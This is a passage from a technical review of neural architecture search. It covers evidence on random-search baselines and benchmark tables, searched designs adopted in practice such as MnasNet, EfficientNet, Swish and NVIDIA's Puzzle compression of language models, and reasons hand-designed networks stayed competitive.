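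Changing the training recipe made a larger difference. The team trained eight random networks from the DARTS space with a plain recipe, then retrained them with cutout and other regularisation, automatically chosen image distortions, more filters and 1,500 epochs instead of 600. Together these changes raised accuracy by more than three percentage points. The best of the eight reached 98.15%, a quarter of a point below the record. The comparison slightly overstates the effect of training, because adding filters also changes the architecture.

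To see how much the choice of cell matters, the team trained 214 random networks from the DARTS space. Accuracy averaged 97.03% and ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, so the best network was only half a point above the average. Retraining 32 networks with a new seed changed their accuracy by 0.13 points on average and reversed the order of about a quarter of the pairs (Kendall's *τ* of 0.48).

Comparing figures from different papers is risky even when the search space and training recipe are nominally the same. The average random network in this experiment had an error of 2.97%, which is lower than the 3.29% that Liu and colleagues reported for the best of 24 random networks and the 3.03% for the network that Li and Talwalkar selected from more than 700 using early-stopping search.

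### Comparing whole search spaces

Radosavovic and colleagues proposed comparing search spaces directly. They sampled networks at random from each space and calculated *F*(*e*), the share with an error below *e*. They weighted the samples so that differences in network size would not affect the result. About 1,000 networks per space were enough for the comparison.

They applied this to the spaces of five search methods. The DARTS space was the best, and the older NASNet and AmoebaNet spaces were the worst. The share of networks below one error threshold was 51 percentage points higher in the DARTS space than in the NASNet space. Some of the progress that papers credited to new search strategies therefore probably came from better spaces. However, earlier searches had contributed to those spaces. The PNAS space, for example, left out five operations that the NASNet search had not selected.

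A space of variants of ResNeXt, a hand-designed network, performed as well as the DARTS space when networks had the same number of weights, and slightly worse when they used the same amount of computation. *Designing Network Design Spaces* (2020) extended this idea by having people refine a whole space step by step instead of searching for one network.

### Benchmarks of stored results

Running each search method hundreds of times would settle many of these questions, but few groups had the computing power. For *NAS-Bench-101*, Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) trained every network in a small search space, about 423,000 in all, three times at each of four training lengths. This took more than 100 TPU-years. A search method can now look up a network's accuracy in a table instead of training the network.

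The tables provided good evidence for guided search. Ying and colleagues ran each method 500 times. The best three (SMAC, BOHB and evolution with the ageing rule) began to outperform random search after about 25 networks, and they reached its final accuracy about five times faster. TPE, another guided method, did no better than random search. Hyperband gained less than usual, probably because short training runs ranked the networks poorly.

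Random search left room for improvement in this space. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) reports that the network random search chose after 2,000 draws averaged 93.66% accuracy on the test set, compared with 94.18% for an ideal choice. By the formula above, about 210 of the 423,000 networks would still rank above the best of 2,000 draws.

*NAS-Bench-201* (Dong and Yang, 2020) tabulates the accuracy of 15,625 cells on three datasets. The searches chose cells using CIFAR-10, and the table also shows how accurate those cells were after training on two harder datasets. One of these, ImageNet-16-120, consists of images from 120 ImageNet classes, shrunk to 16 pixels a side.

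| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | ImageNet-16-120 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 93.70 | 71.04 | 44.57 |
| Reinforcement learning | 93.85 | 71.71 | 45.24 |
| Evolution | 93.92 | 71.84 | 45.54 |
| ResNet (hand-designed) | 93.97 | 70.86 | 43.63 |
| Best in the space | 94.37 | 73.51 | 47.31 |

On each dataset, evolution closed about a third of the gap between random search and the best network in the space. Over 500 runs, this is far more than chance would produce. But single runs on CIFAR-10 varied by 0.3 to 0.4 points, so if the results are roughly normally distributed, a paper comparing one run of each method would wrongly report random search as the winner about a third of the time.

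None of the six methods with shared weights beat ordinary random search on this benchmark, although Dong and Yang warn that the methods' settings may not have suited it. Local search, a very simple form of guided search, tries small changes to the current network and moves to a better one. In *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search* (2020), it outperformed many leading methods on three benchmarks.

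### Random cells with a familiar pattern

Wan, Ru and colleagues (2022), in *On Redundancy and Diversity in Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*, looked for what good cells in the DARTS space have in common. They used NAS-Bench-301, which predicts the accuracy of any network in that space based on more than 50,000 trained networks. They rated each operation by how much the predicted accuracy changed when they replaced or rewired it. They then removed operations from 30 good architectures, starting with the least important, and could remove about five of the 16 before accuracy fell significantly.

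Of the best architectures, 98.5% had a residual link, a skip connection that carries a cell's input past a convolution, as in ResNet. Only about half of random architectures would have one. Wan and colleagues then drew cells at random under two rules: skip connections had to run from both inputs to the first inner node, and every other operation had to be a separable convolution, a type that takes little computation and filters each channel separately before mixing them.

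Two random architectures trained at full size had errors of 2.27% and 2.29% on CIFAR-10. Nine published architectures found by search methods, retrained with the same recipe, had errors of 2.27% to 2.92%. On ImageNet, the two random architectures had errors of 24.4% and 23.9%, compared with 24.0% for the best searched architecture in the comparison, which had slightly fewer weights.

The two rules came from an analysis of thousands of networks, many of them found by search methods, so search contributed something to the design of these cells. But Wan and colleagues could recover most of their findings from only 200 trained networks. Years of search in this space had found little that human designers did not already know, since hand-designed networks such as Xception already combined residual links with separable convolutions.

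### Where guided search wins

Defenders of architecture search reply that a strong random baseline only shows that the search space is good. White and colleagues note that random search does well in highly engineered spaces, where a large share of the networks perform well, but poorly in some large spaces. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020) reports that a carefully implemented search with shared weights clearly beat random search on ImageNet, and that its lead grew in larger spaces.

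How well random search performs depends on the share of good networks in the search space, which tends to be smaller in broad spaces that nobody has refined. Evolution and reinforcement learning both beat random search in the controlled comparison by Real and colleagues, which used the NASNet search space. Radosavovic and colleagues later ranked that space among the worst of the five they compared. The DARTS space ranked best, and random search is hard to beat there even though the space is enormous.

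Random search's results can depend heavily on the search space. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model designs a network with slots and proposes alternatives for each slot. Evolution and random search each won on three of six tasks in this space. On three of the six tasks, random search reached errors of 0.46%, 11.28% and 33.51% with 160 trials, compared with 12.99%, 69.10% and 38.54% with 1,000 trials in einspace, a much more general search space.

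The defenders are right that guided search can beat random search, but their argument undermines many of the papers they want to defend. If random search does nearly as well as guided search in a given search space, high accuracy there is poor evidence for a new strategy. Wan and colleagues estimated that almost 80% of the papers on new methods at three leading conferences in the preceding year relied at least partly on the DARTS space or closely related ones, and about 60% used nothing else. Applied work can have the same problem. In *Neural Architecture Search in operational context* (2021), random search performed about as well as DARTS at analysing aerial or satellite images.

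### Checklists and later practice

Lindauer and Hutter turned these criticisms into 14 recommendations and a checklist for authors and reviewers. They ask researchers to release their code, repeat runs with different seeds, compare methods on the same benchmark, and include both random baselines. They define a benchmark as a fixed dataset, search space and training code, including the training hyperparameters.

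They also want papers to count the whole cost. If a method runs *k* searches and then tests the *k* resulting networks to choose one, its cost is

$$k\,(T_{\text{search}}+T_{\text{valid}}),$$

plus the time to train the final network if the user needs a working model. Any tuning of the search method itself on a new dataset should count too. Otherwise, they argue, people have merely replaced designing networks by hand with tuning the search by hand.

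Practice has improved, though unevenly. Lindauer and Hutter observed that researchers were releasing code far more often, partly because major conferences had begun asking for reproducibility checklists. Some recent work meets most of the conditions for a fair test. For example, *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (2026) compares its agents with random choice from the same options, on the same trained networks, with 250 evaluations per run. It also averages each candidate's validation score over three seeds.

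Benchmarks that have become too easy remain in use. *LM-Searcher* (2025) tests a language model on NAS-Bench-201, but its results table includes a method from 2022 that already matches the best possible test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Only ImageNet-16-120 leaves room for improvement, and that room is less than one percentage point.

Some accounts now overrate random search. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* states that random search often matches or beats structured search at a fixed budget, because only a few hyperparameters matter much. That explains why random search beats grid search, but not why it would match evolution, which did better than random search on both NAS-Bench-101 and NAS-Bench-201.

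## Searched designs that were adopted in practice

A searched design can be worth using even if random search would have found one nearly as good. Adoption can mean that a design runs in a product, or that people outside the team that made it use it as a default starting point. In every well-documented case, people designed a large part of the adopted design by hand.

### Networks for phones

NASNet-A was accurate but slow on phones. Its phone-sized version needs about as many operations per picture as MobileNetV1, a hand-designed network, yet takes 183 milliseconds on a Pixel phone, against 113. For *MnasNet* (2018), a Google team therefore put measured time into the objective. Their program trained each candidate *m* on ImageNet for five epochs, timed it on a Pixel 1 and maximised

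$$\text{ACC}(m)\times\left[\frac{\text{LAT}(m)}{T}\right]^{-0.07}.$$

ACC is the accuracy, LAT the latency (time per picture) and *T* the target latency, 75 milliseconds. The team had observed that doubling the latency usually raises accuracy by about 5% in relative terms. With this exponent, doubling the latency multiplies the score by 0.953, which almost exactly cancels a 5% gain, so networks faster or slower than the target can get similar scores.

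People had narrowed the search space around MobileNetV2, then the leading hand-designed phone network. The program chose the operations for each block of the network. A block could have one layer more or fewer than in MobileNetV2, and 0.75, 1 or 1.25 times as many filters. The search sampled about 8,000 networks in 4.5 days on 64 TPUs, or 288 TPU-days.

The main result, MnasNet-A1, reached 75.2% accuracy at 78 milliseconds, compared with 72.0% at 75 milliseconds for MobileNetV2. Without squeeze-and-excitation, a hand-designed component that reweights a layer's channels, the search still reached 74.5%. But the latency objective was not enough without a better search space. When the team used it with the old NASNet cells, the search found only a network with 72.0% accuracy at 100 milliseconds, which is slower than MobileNetV2 and no more accurate.

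*Searching for MobileNetV3* (2019) used MnasNet-A1 as the starting point for its larger network. A second algorithm, NetAdapt, then repeatedly tried small cuts to the layers and kept the one with the best trade-off between accuracy and time. Engineers then changed parts of the network that the search could not change. They moved a slow layer after the final averaging step, saving 7 milliseconds, and halved the number of filters in the first layer, saving 2 more.

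| Network | Design | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Pixel 1 latency (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | By hand | 72.0 | 64 |
| MnasNet-A1 | Searched | 75.2 | 71 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | Searched, then edited by hand | 75.2 | 51 |

The times are a little lower than in the earlier paper. The two hand edits account for nearly half of the 20-millisecond difference between MnasNet-A1 and MobileNetV3-Large.

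For the smaller network, the team ran a new search with an exponent of −0.15, because accuracy changes more steeply with latency at that size. MobileNetV3-Small reached 67.4% accuracy at 15.8 milliseconds, while a scaled-down MobileNetV2 reached 60.8% at 16.6. Other researchers have since used MobileNetV3 as a ready-made component. *Efficient Deep Learning Architectures for Fast Identification of Bacterial Strains* (2021), for example, starts from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

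### EfficientNet

Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, reused the MnasNet search space but replaced latency with the number of operations, because they had no particular device in mind. The search produced a small network, EfficientNet-B0. They enlarged it with a rule of their own that has one adjustable number, *φ*:

$$\text{depth}\times 1.2^{\varphi},\qquad \text{width}\times 1.1^{\varphi},\qquad \text{image side}\times 1.15^{\varphi}.$$

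Computation grows in proportion to the depth, the square of the width and the square of the image side, so raising *φ* by one multiplies it by 1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15², or about 1.92. Tan and Le found the three constants with a small grid search on B0, constraining this factor to be roughly two. At *φ* = 3, the network has 1.7 times as many layers and 1.3 times as many filters per layer as B0, takes images 1.5 times as wide, and needs about seven times the computation.

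EfficientNet-B0 classified 77.1% of ImageNet pictures correctly, using 0.39 billion operations per picture. ResNet-50, a hand-designed network, reached 76.0% with 4.1 billion. The largest version, EfficientNet-B7, equalled the record of 84.3% with about an eighth as many weights as the record-holder and ran 6.1 times as fast. The rule used to scale B0 up to B7 also improved hand-designed MobileNets and ResNets, so the search explains only part of EfficientNet's performance.

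EfficientNet became a common starting point for work on images. For instance, *Phase Recognition in Contrast-Enhanced CT Scans based on Deep Learning* (2022) uses it as the main architecture for medical scans.

### A searched formula and searched distortions

Between layers, a network passes each unit's output through a simple formula called an activation function. The usual choice was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For *Searching for Activation Functions* (2017), researchers at Google searched for alternatives, and the best was Swish:

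$$f(x)=x\cdot\text{sigmoid}(\beta x)=\frac{x}{1+e^{-\beta x}}.$$

With *β* = 1, Swish turns an input of 3 into 2.86 and an input of −1 into −0.27. It consistently outperformed ReLU, even in networks designed and tuned for ReLU. People could adopt it by changing one line of code.

The automated search that produced the Swish activation function partly rediscovered a human idea. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) describes Swish as the first activation function found this way, but credits the version with *β* = 1 to earlier work by Elfwing and colleagues.

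The MobileNetV3 team replaced the sigmoid in Swish with straight-line segments, which phones compute faster. This version, h-swish, raised accuracy from 74.5% to 75.2% and added about a millisecond of running time. The team contributed a fast implementation of h-swish that became the default in TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running networks on phones. Many language models use Swish inside SwiGLU, a hand-designed feed-forward layer.

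*AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) applied search to data augmentation, the practice of distorting training pictures to add variety. People supplied the list of distortions, such as rotating or shearing, and the search selected pairs of them and set the probability and strength of each distortion. The final policy contains 25 pairs and applies one at random to each picture. It raised the record accuracy on ImageNet from 83.1% to 83.5% and cut the lowest error on CIFAR-10 from 2.1% to 1.5%. According to *Population Based Augmentation* (2019), the search had to train thousands of models.

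*RandAugment* (2019) reduces all these choices to two settings, the number of distortions applied to each picture and a single strength for all of them. It picks the distortions at random with equal probability. On ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and two other datasets, it matched or beat every earlier automated method. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) notes that a simple grid search over the two settings is enough.

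AutoAugment's finer choices may have added so little because it searched on a proxy task, using small networks and part of the data. According to *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021), larger networks and datasets need stronger distortion, so a policy tuned on a small task can be wrong for a large one. Two settings are few enough to tune directly on the real task.

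### Meta's ranking models

Meta's ranking models predict, among other things, whether a user will click on an item. In *Rankitect*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared models found by search with the company's strongest click model, which engineers had improved for years. They measured quality by normalised entropy, a rescaled prediction loss, and considered a reduction of 0.10% significant.

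The first search assembled networks from basic operations, with about 10¹¹⁴ possibilities. It trained 5,000 candidates on 3 billion examples each, trained the best 100 further and kept four. One of these lowered the loss by 0.10%, but the four needed between 14.5 and 24 units of computation on the paper's relative scale, compared with 5 for the production model. During the search, Meta's engineers invented a new architecture, DHEN, which was more accurate but needed even more computation. Enlarged versions of the searched networks had about the same trade-off between accuracy and computation as DHEN.

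The team then kept DHEN's layout and searched only the sizes of its parts. The largest version had 93 sizes to set, with nine options for each. With almost the same amount of computation, the resulting model beat the DHEN tuned by engineers by slightly more than 0.02%, about a fifth of the gain that the team called significant. This search took 256 GPU-days, compared with about 13,400 for the first, partly because the search space was narrower and partly because candidates shared weights.

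A smaller network from the DHEN search significantly outperformed the production model in a live test on another Meta product. An older AutoML system already in production at Meta had found a slightly more accurate candidate for the same product, but that candidate exceeded the computing limit and had taken eight times as many GPU-hours to find.

### Cheaper language models

Since 2024, companies have used architecture search on language models mainly to cut the cost of running them. Most of these searches start from a trained model. Each layer of the model has an attention part that looks up earlier tokens and a feed-forward part that processes the result. Attention stores data called keys and values for every earlier token, so long texts require a lot of memory.

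In *Puzzle*, Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024) applied search to Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's language model with 70 billion weights and 80 layers. For each layer, they defined six options for the attention part and nine for the feed-forward part. These included keeping the original part, using a smaller version and removing the part. The 54 combinations per layer give about 10¹³⁸ possible models across the 80 layers.

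The method avoids training whole candidates. It first trains each replacement part separately to imitate the original, then puts it into the original model alone and measures how far the model's predictions shift. Let *s<sub>ij</sub>* be that shift for option *j* in layer *i*, and *c<sub>ij</sub>* the option's measured cost in time or memory. The program sets *x<sub>ij</sub>* to 1 for the options it picks and 0 for the rest, and solves

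$$\min_x\sum_{i,j}s_{ij}x_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i,j}c_{ij}x_{ij}\le C,\qquad\sum_j x_{ij}=1\ \text{for each layer } i.$$

The real problem has several limits like *C*, one each for memory, latency and throughput (tokens per second). Standard software finds good solutions within seconds. Adding up the shifts ignores interactions between changes in different layers, so the team finally trained the assembled model to imitate the original on 45 billion tokens, compared with the 15 trillion used to train Llama.

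The resulting model, Nemotron-51B, produced 1.76 to 2.17 times as many tokens per GPU as the original, depending on the lengths of the input and output, and kept 98.4% of its benchmark accuracy. Letting the search replace parts with smaller ones, instead of only deleting them, raised the MMLU score before final training from 75.4% to 78.4%.

Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration*, adapted the method to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model holds many feed-forward networks ("experts"), and each token uses only a few of them. The search removed a quarter of the experts, mostly from later layers, and limited attention in eight of the 18 full-attention layers to the latest 8,192 tokens. Throughput rose 1.63-fold for long texts and 1.22-fold for short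 ones on eight GPUs, and 2.82-fold on a single GPU, where the original model barely fitted.

These figures overstate what a user gains, because a model that writes longer answers loses part of its speed advantage. After the team accounted for the number of tokens per answer, the speed advantage was at most 1.29-fold. Average accuracy was 0.8% to 8.2% higher than the original's, depending on how much reasoning the user requested. The smaller model had also received extra reinforcement learning, so the accuracy gain may not come from the architecture.

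The software that runs a model also limits which designs a search can choose. The first Puzzle team had to modify NVIDIA's software, which assumed that every layer stored the same number of keys and values. *Star Elastic* (2026) describes a search that had to give all layers the same sizes because vLLM, a widely used program for running models, could not run models whose layers differed. For a similar reason, *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026) searches over the experts but shrinks all the model's Mamba layers, an alternative to attention that needs less computation, by the same amount.

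NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (October 2026) describes a model for personal computers. Its search, like DARTS, mixes the options with adjustable weights, and it adds a penalty for missing the memory target. The search chose the number and size of the experts in each layer, while people fixed everything else, including a cut from 22 experts per token to nine. The model shrank from 120 to 74 billion weights, and its average score on nine benchmarks fell from 57.6 to 54.7 before further training. Removing weights made the model 1.6 times smaller, but the larger memory saving came from storing most of the remaining weights in about two bits each, which shrank it another 6.7 times, from 148 to 22.1 gigabytes.

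Jet-Nemotron, which Yuxian Gu and colleagues introduced in 2025, also applies architecture search to an already trained model. Other teams search before the main training begins. *Nemotron-Flash* (2025) reports that one such search improved commonsense accuracy by more than 1.2% over every compared model with about 500 million weights.

The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Liquid AI, a company that makes models for phones and laptops, searched for an architecture. The team ran every candidate on a Samsung phone and an AMD laptop chip, and discarded those that were too slow or used too much memory. They also trained candidates and compared them on more than 50 evaluations. The options included many recent alternatives to attention, but the search repeatedly selected a simple mixture of short convolutions and attention. The model with 1.2 billion weights has ten convolution layers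 and six attention layers.

| Model | Reading a 1,000-token prompt (tokens per second) | Writing (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2-1.2B | 335 | 70 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 229 | 55 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 140 | 40 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 377 | 68 |

These speeds are from a Samsung Galaxy S25. LFM2 is about twice as fast as some models of similar size, but Google's Gemma 3 processes prompts faster and generates text almost as fast.

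In its earlier prototype, Liquid AI measured quality by perplexity and efficiency by the size of the stored keys and values. Neither measure reliably predicted task scores or speed on a device. The company says that measuring those two things directly made much more difference than the details of the search space or the choice of search strategy.

### Conditions for a useful search

Search was most clearly useful when a program could measure what users cared about, people had narrowed the options to variants of a good design, and the hardware was known. The Evolved Transformer came from a much broader search space and was not designed for a particular device, and its advantage at full size was small.

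EfficientNet became a default choice although its search did not take the target device into account. EfficientNet-B1 needs a sixteenth of the operations of ResNet-152, a larger hand-designed network, but runs only 5.7 times as fast. Counting operations may therefore badly overstate the gain in speed.

AutoAugment had a measurable objective and a record result, but these did not prove that its search was necessary. After researchers reduced the problem to two settings, a grid search did as well as reinforcement learning.

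## Why hand-designed architectures stayed competitive

In 2019 EfficientNet, whose base network was found by neural architecture search, equalled the ImageNet record. By 2022 hand-designed networks, built mostly from existing parts, were at least as accurate and ran faster. In language modelling, the hand-designed Transformer has remained the standard architecture with only small changes.

### Image networks

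For *Designing Network Design Spaces*, a team at Facebook began with about 10¹⁸ variants of the hand-designed ResNeXt and narrowed them down in steps. At each step the researchers trained 500 random networks for ten epochs, looked for what the good ones had in common and made it a rule. One rule was that no stage of the network may be narrower than the stage before it. The last rule makes the blocks widen along a straight line:

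$$u_j = w_0 + w_a\,j.$$

Here *u<sub>j</sub>* is the width of block *j* before rounding, *w*<sub>0</sub> is the starting width and *w<sub>a</sub>* is the slope. This left about 300 million networks, called RegNets. A random sample of about 32 of them is likely to include a good one.

The team then trained EfficientNets and RegNets for 100 epochs with the same basic setup. The times are for classifying 64 images on one GPU.

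| EfficientNet | Error (%) | Time (ms) | RegNet with similar operations: error (%) | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 24.9 | 34 | 25.9 | 19 |
| B2 | 23.4 | 68 | 23.7 | 22 |
| B4 | 21.2 | 240 | 20.6 | 68 |
| B5 | 21.5 | 504 | 20.1 | 113 |

EfficientNet was more accurate at small sizes and RegNet at large ones, and RegNet was always faster. The training recipe used in the comparison evidently did not suit the largest EfficientNet, since B5 did worse than the smaller B4. With its own recipe, B5 has an error of 16.7%. RegNet is also only partly a hand design, because each RegNet in the comparison was the best of 25 random draws.

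In *Revisiting ResNets* (2021), Bello, Fedus and colleagues raised the accuracy of a 200-layer version of ResNet, a design from 2015, from 79.0% to 82.2% by changing only how they trained it. The team included Barret Zoph, who had helped to start the field of architecture search. Two small changes to the network's layout, both several years old, brought its accuracy to 83.4%. Rescaled versions of this network trained 1.7 to 2.7 times as fast on TPUs as EfficientNets of similar accuracy.

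In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 80.4% without changing its architecture, by using a better training recipe for 600 epochs. EfficientNet-B2 also reached 80.4% with this recipe. It needs only a quarter as many operations as ResNet-50 but ran slower on their GPU, classifying 1,787 images per second against 2,537. The four smallest EfficientNets ended within 0.3 points of their published accuracy, probably because their original recipe was already strong. Much of EfficientNet's published lead over ResNet-50 therefore came from comparing a new recipe with an old one.

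In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) changed ResNet-50 step by step to resemble a Transformer but kept it purely convolutional.

| Change | Accuracy afterwards (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 76.1 |
| Training recipe borrowed from Transformers | 78.8 |
| Different number of blocks per stage, simpler first layer | 79.5 |
| Depthwise convolutions (one filter per channel) in a wider network | 80.5 |
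| Blocks that widen in the middle, 7×7 filters | 80.6 |
| Fewer activation functions | 81.3 |
| Fewer and simpler normalisation layers | 81.5 |
| Separate layers for shrinking the picture | 82.0 |

None of the changes that produced ConvNeXt was new. A larger version reached 85.1% accuracy on ImageNet at 96 images per second, compared with 84.3% at 55 for EfficientNet-B7. ConvNeXt roughly matched EfficientNetV2, a newer family found by architecture search. When both were trained on ImageNet alone, EfficientNetV2-L was ahead, with 85.7% at 84 images per second against 85.5% at 50. After pretraining on 14 million images, a smaller ConvNeXt equalled EfficientNetV2-L at 86.8% and ran 14% faster.

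The Vision Transformer was a larger departure. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut each picture into patches and fed them to an almost unmodified Transformer. With enough pretraining data, it competed with the best convolutional networks and took much less computation to train. Bello and colleagues list its ImageNet accuracy as 88.6%, against 88.4% for a very large EfficientNet trained with 130 million extra unlabelled pictures.

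Convolutional networks remained competitive, however. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) pretrained convolutional networks called NFNets with up to 110,000 TPU core-hours. The networks matched Vision Transformers trained with a similar amount of computation, and the best reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet.

### Language models

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tested dozens of published changes to the Transformer in one codebase, with the same data and hyperparameters, and found that most did not help. Their baseline had 223 million weights, and most variants had about as many weights or used about as much computation.

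| Model | Final pretraining loss | Language understanding (SuperGLUE) | Summaries (ROUGE-2) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer | 1.838 | 71.7 | 17.8 | 26.6 |
| Evolved Transformer | 1.863 | 73.7 | 10.8 | 26.6 |
| Swish | 1.847 | 73.8 | 17.7 | 26.8 |
| Gate without an activation function | 1.798 | 75.3 | 18.0 | 26.5 |
| Gate with Swish (SwiGLU) | 1.789 | 76.0 | 18.2 | 27.0 |

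The Evolved Transformer, the searched design in the table, did better than the plain Transformer on language understanding but much worse on summaries, and it ran 12% fewer training steps per second. Swish, the searched activation function, did not lower the loss by itself, but it did as part of SwiGLU, in which the feed-forward layer multiplies two transformations of its input. Most of that benefit came from the multiplication, which people devised. Multiplying without any activation function gave four-fifths of the final reduction in loss, and three-fifths of the reduction early in training, where the figures are averages of five runs.

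Narang and colleagues checked whether they had implemented or tuned the changes poorly. They asked the inventors of 12 methods to review the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct. They also tried 25 configurations of one disappointing variant, the Universal Transformer. Only two did better than their first attempt, and neither matched the plain Transformer. The researchers concluded that many changes work only in the code and on the tasks they were developed for. Several of the helpful changes came from the codebase they were using.

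Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, when they tried 19 changes, most of them recent, on a model with 1.2 billion weights. After a correction for the number of tests, two changes were significantly better than the baseline and five were significantly worse. One of the two better changes failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion weights. The test was strict because every change had to work with the baseline's hyperparameters. It may also have been unfair to some changes. For example, the team could implement only part of HyperConnections, whose inventors reported success with a far larger model.

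### Good designs already in the search space

Perhaps people had already filled the search spaces with proven parts, leaving little to gain from searching. That would explain why random cells matched searched ones in the DARTS space, and why 25 random draws were enough for RegNet to compete with EfficientNet. ConvNeXt introduced no new parts, which also suggests that people had found the useful ones by the time the searches began.

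The narrowness of search spaces only partly explains why hand-designed architectures stayed competitive. *Primer* (So et al., 2021) searched a broad space of programs built from basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Of random programs as long as the Transformer's, 78% became numerically unstable within five minutes of training. There was plenty left to find in that space, but the search had to start from copies of the Transformer. Narrow spaces also can't explain the Vision Transformer, which lay outside the convolutional spaces that most image searches explored.

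### Training and data

If training methods matter more than architecture, then architecture search addresses the smaller part of the problem, and an old network can catch up without it. The image results support this well. Training methods produced about three-quarters of the improvement that Bello and colleagues made to ResNet, and nearly half of the improvement from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt. Data matter too, since extra pretraining data moved ConvNeXt from slightly behind EfficientNetV2 to slightly ahead of it.

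But a better recipe cannot explain differences that remain when every network uses it. With one fixed recipe, the changes in layout from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt still added 3.2 points. The best recipe also depends on the layout, so giving two networks the same recipe is not always a fair test of their layouts. Wightman and colleagues tuned one recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, a small Vision Transformer. ResNet-50 won with its own recipe, 79.9% to 79.6%, and lost with DeiT-S's, 79.2% to 80.4%.

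For image models, this is the best-supported explanation. The evidence is weaker for language models, because Narang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues kept the training recipe fixed and still found that most architecture changes made little difference.

### Small tests and large networks

A search has only enough compute for small or brief training runs, so it may choose designs that do well only under those conditions. Bello and colleagues compared wider ResNets with deeper ones at several training lengths. The wider networks did better after 10 epochs, but the deeper ones did better by a large margin after 350. EfficientNet's scaling rule, tuned on its smallest network, was not the best for larger ones. Increasing image resolution more slowly as the networks were scaled up gave faster EfficientNets at the same accuracy.

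"Designing Network Design Spaces", which introduced RegNet, found that depthwise convolutions and blocks that widen in the middle made networks worse when trained for 25 epochs. ConvNeXt, trained for 300 epochs, uses both. The networks also differ in other ways, so training length may not fully explain the discrepancy.

*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures for language modelling at many sizes and found that the best one can change with scale. The score used to rank architectures can also be misleading. Zhao and colleagues tested a form of attention that replaces the usual softmax with a sigmoid. Its validation loss was only 2.4% higher than the baseline's, so a search guided by loss would have ranked the two close together, but its average accuracy on 12 tasks was 32%, against the baseline's 48%.

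Small tests can still reveal large differences. RegNets remained better on average than the unrestricted networks when the team used more computation and longer training. Zhao and colleagues managed to train seven of the promising changes at 3 billion weights, and all seven beat the baseline there, although their ranking changed. They trained the larger baseline only once, so an unlucky run could have made all seven look better than they were.

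### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit computation work best in the long run. Researchers build their knowledge into systems because it helps in the short term, but computation keeps getting cheaper, and methods that can use more of it overtake those designs. For neural networks, this suggests choosing a simple architecture and making it bigger. Bello and colleagues similarly recommend starting with a simple network that suits the hardware and training it at several sizes, instead of using most of the budget to search for the best small one.

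Comparing the Vision Transformer with NFNets supports scale more than simplicity as the reason hand-designed architectures stayed competitive. The Vision Transformer has very little built in that is specific to images, but NFNets, which have convolution built in, did as well with the same computation.

Researchers can also refine an architecture and scale it up. Halving the computation an architecture needs is worth as much as doubling the hardware, and if the saving persists at larger sizes, researchers can combine the two gains. The argument against refinement works only if the savings shrink with scale or take too many resources to find.

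"The Bitter Lesson" can also support architecture search. Sutton favours methods that Michael Nielsen summarises as search and learning over built-in human knowledge, and a hand-designed network is an example of such knowledge. Sutton ends by asking for "AI agents that can discover like we can". On this reading, the early architecture searches were too small and too narrow, and larger ones should eventually design better networks than people do.

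That may prove right, but architecture search must train a network to score it, whereas a chess program can score a position in a tiny fraction of a second. If the candidate networks must grow along with the networks people want to build, extra computation will not let the search test many more of them.

### Hardware and software

Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) is named for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better. For example, a rescaled ResNet and EfficientNet-B6 both reach 84.0% accuracy on ImageNet. The ResNet needs 1.8 times as many operations and has 3.8 times as many weights, yet it trains 2.7 times as fast on TPUs and uses less than half the memory. EfficientNet's depthwise convolutions do little arithmetic for each number fetched from memory, so the chip spends much of its time waiting for data.

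The advantage can reinforce itself. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for Transformers could keep researchers from developing alternatives that might be better in the long run.

Hardware explains differences in speed much better than differences in accuracy. It cannot explain why most Transformer variants failed to reach a lower loss after the same number of training steps. New designs can also displace old ones, as the Transformer displaced recurrent networks. Part of EfficientNet's disadvantage was avoidable, because a search can measure speed on the target device, as the MnasNet search did.

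### Primer

Primer is the strongest evidence that search had something to add to the Transformer. David So and colleagues evolved about 25,000 programs and judged each by its perplexity after a fixed amount of training. A full evaluation would have taken 24 TPU-hours per program, but dropping poor candidates early reduced the average to 1.1.

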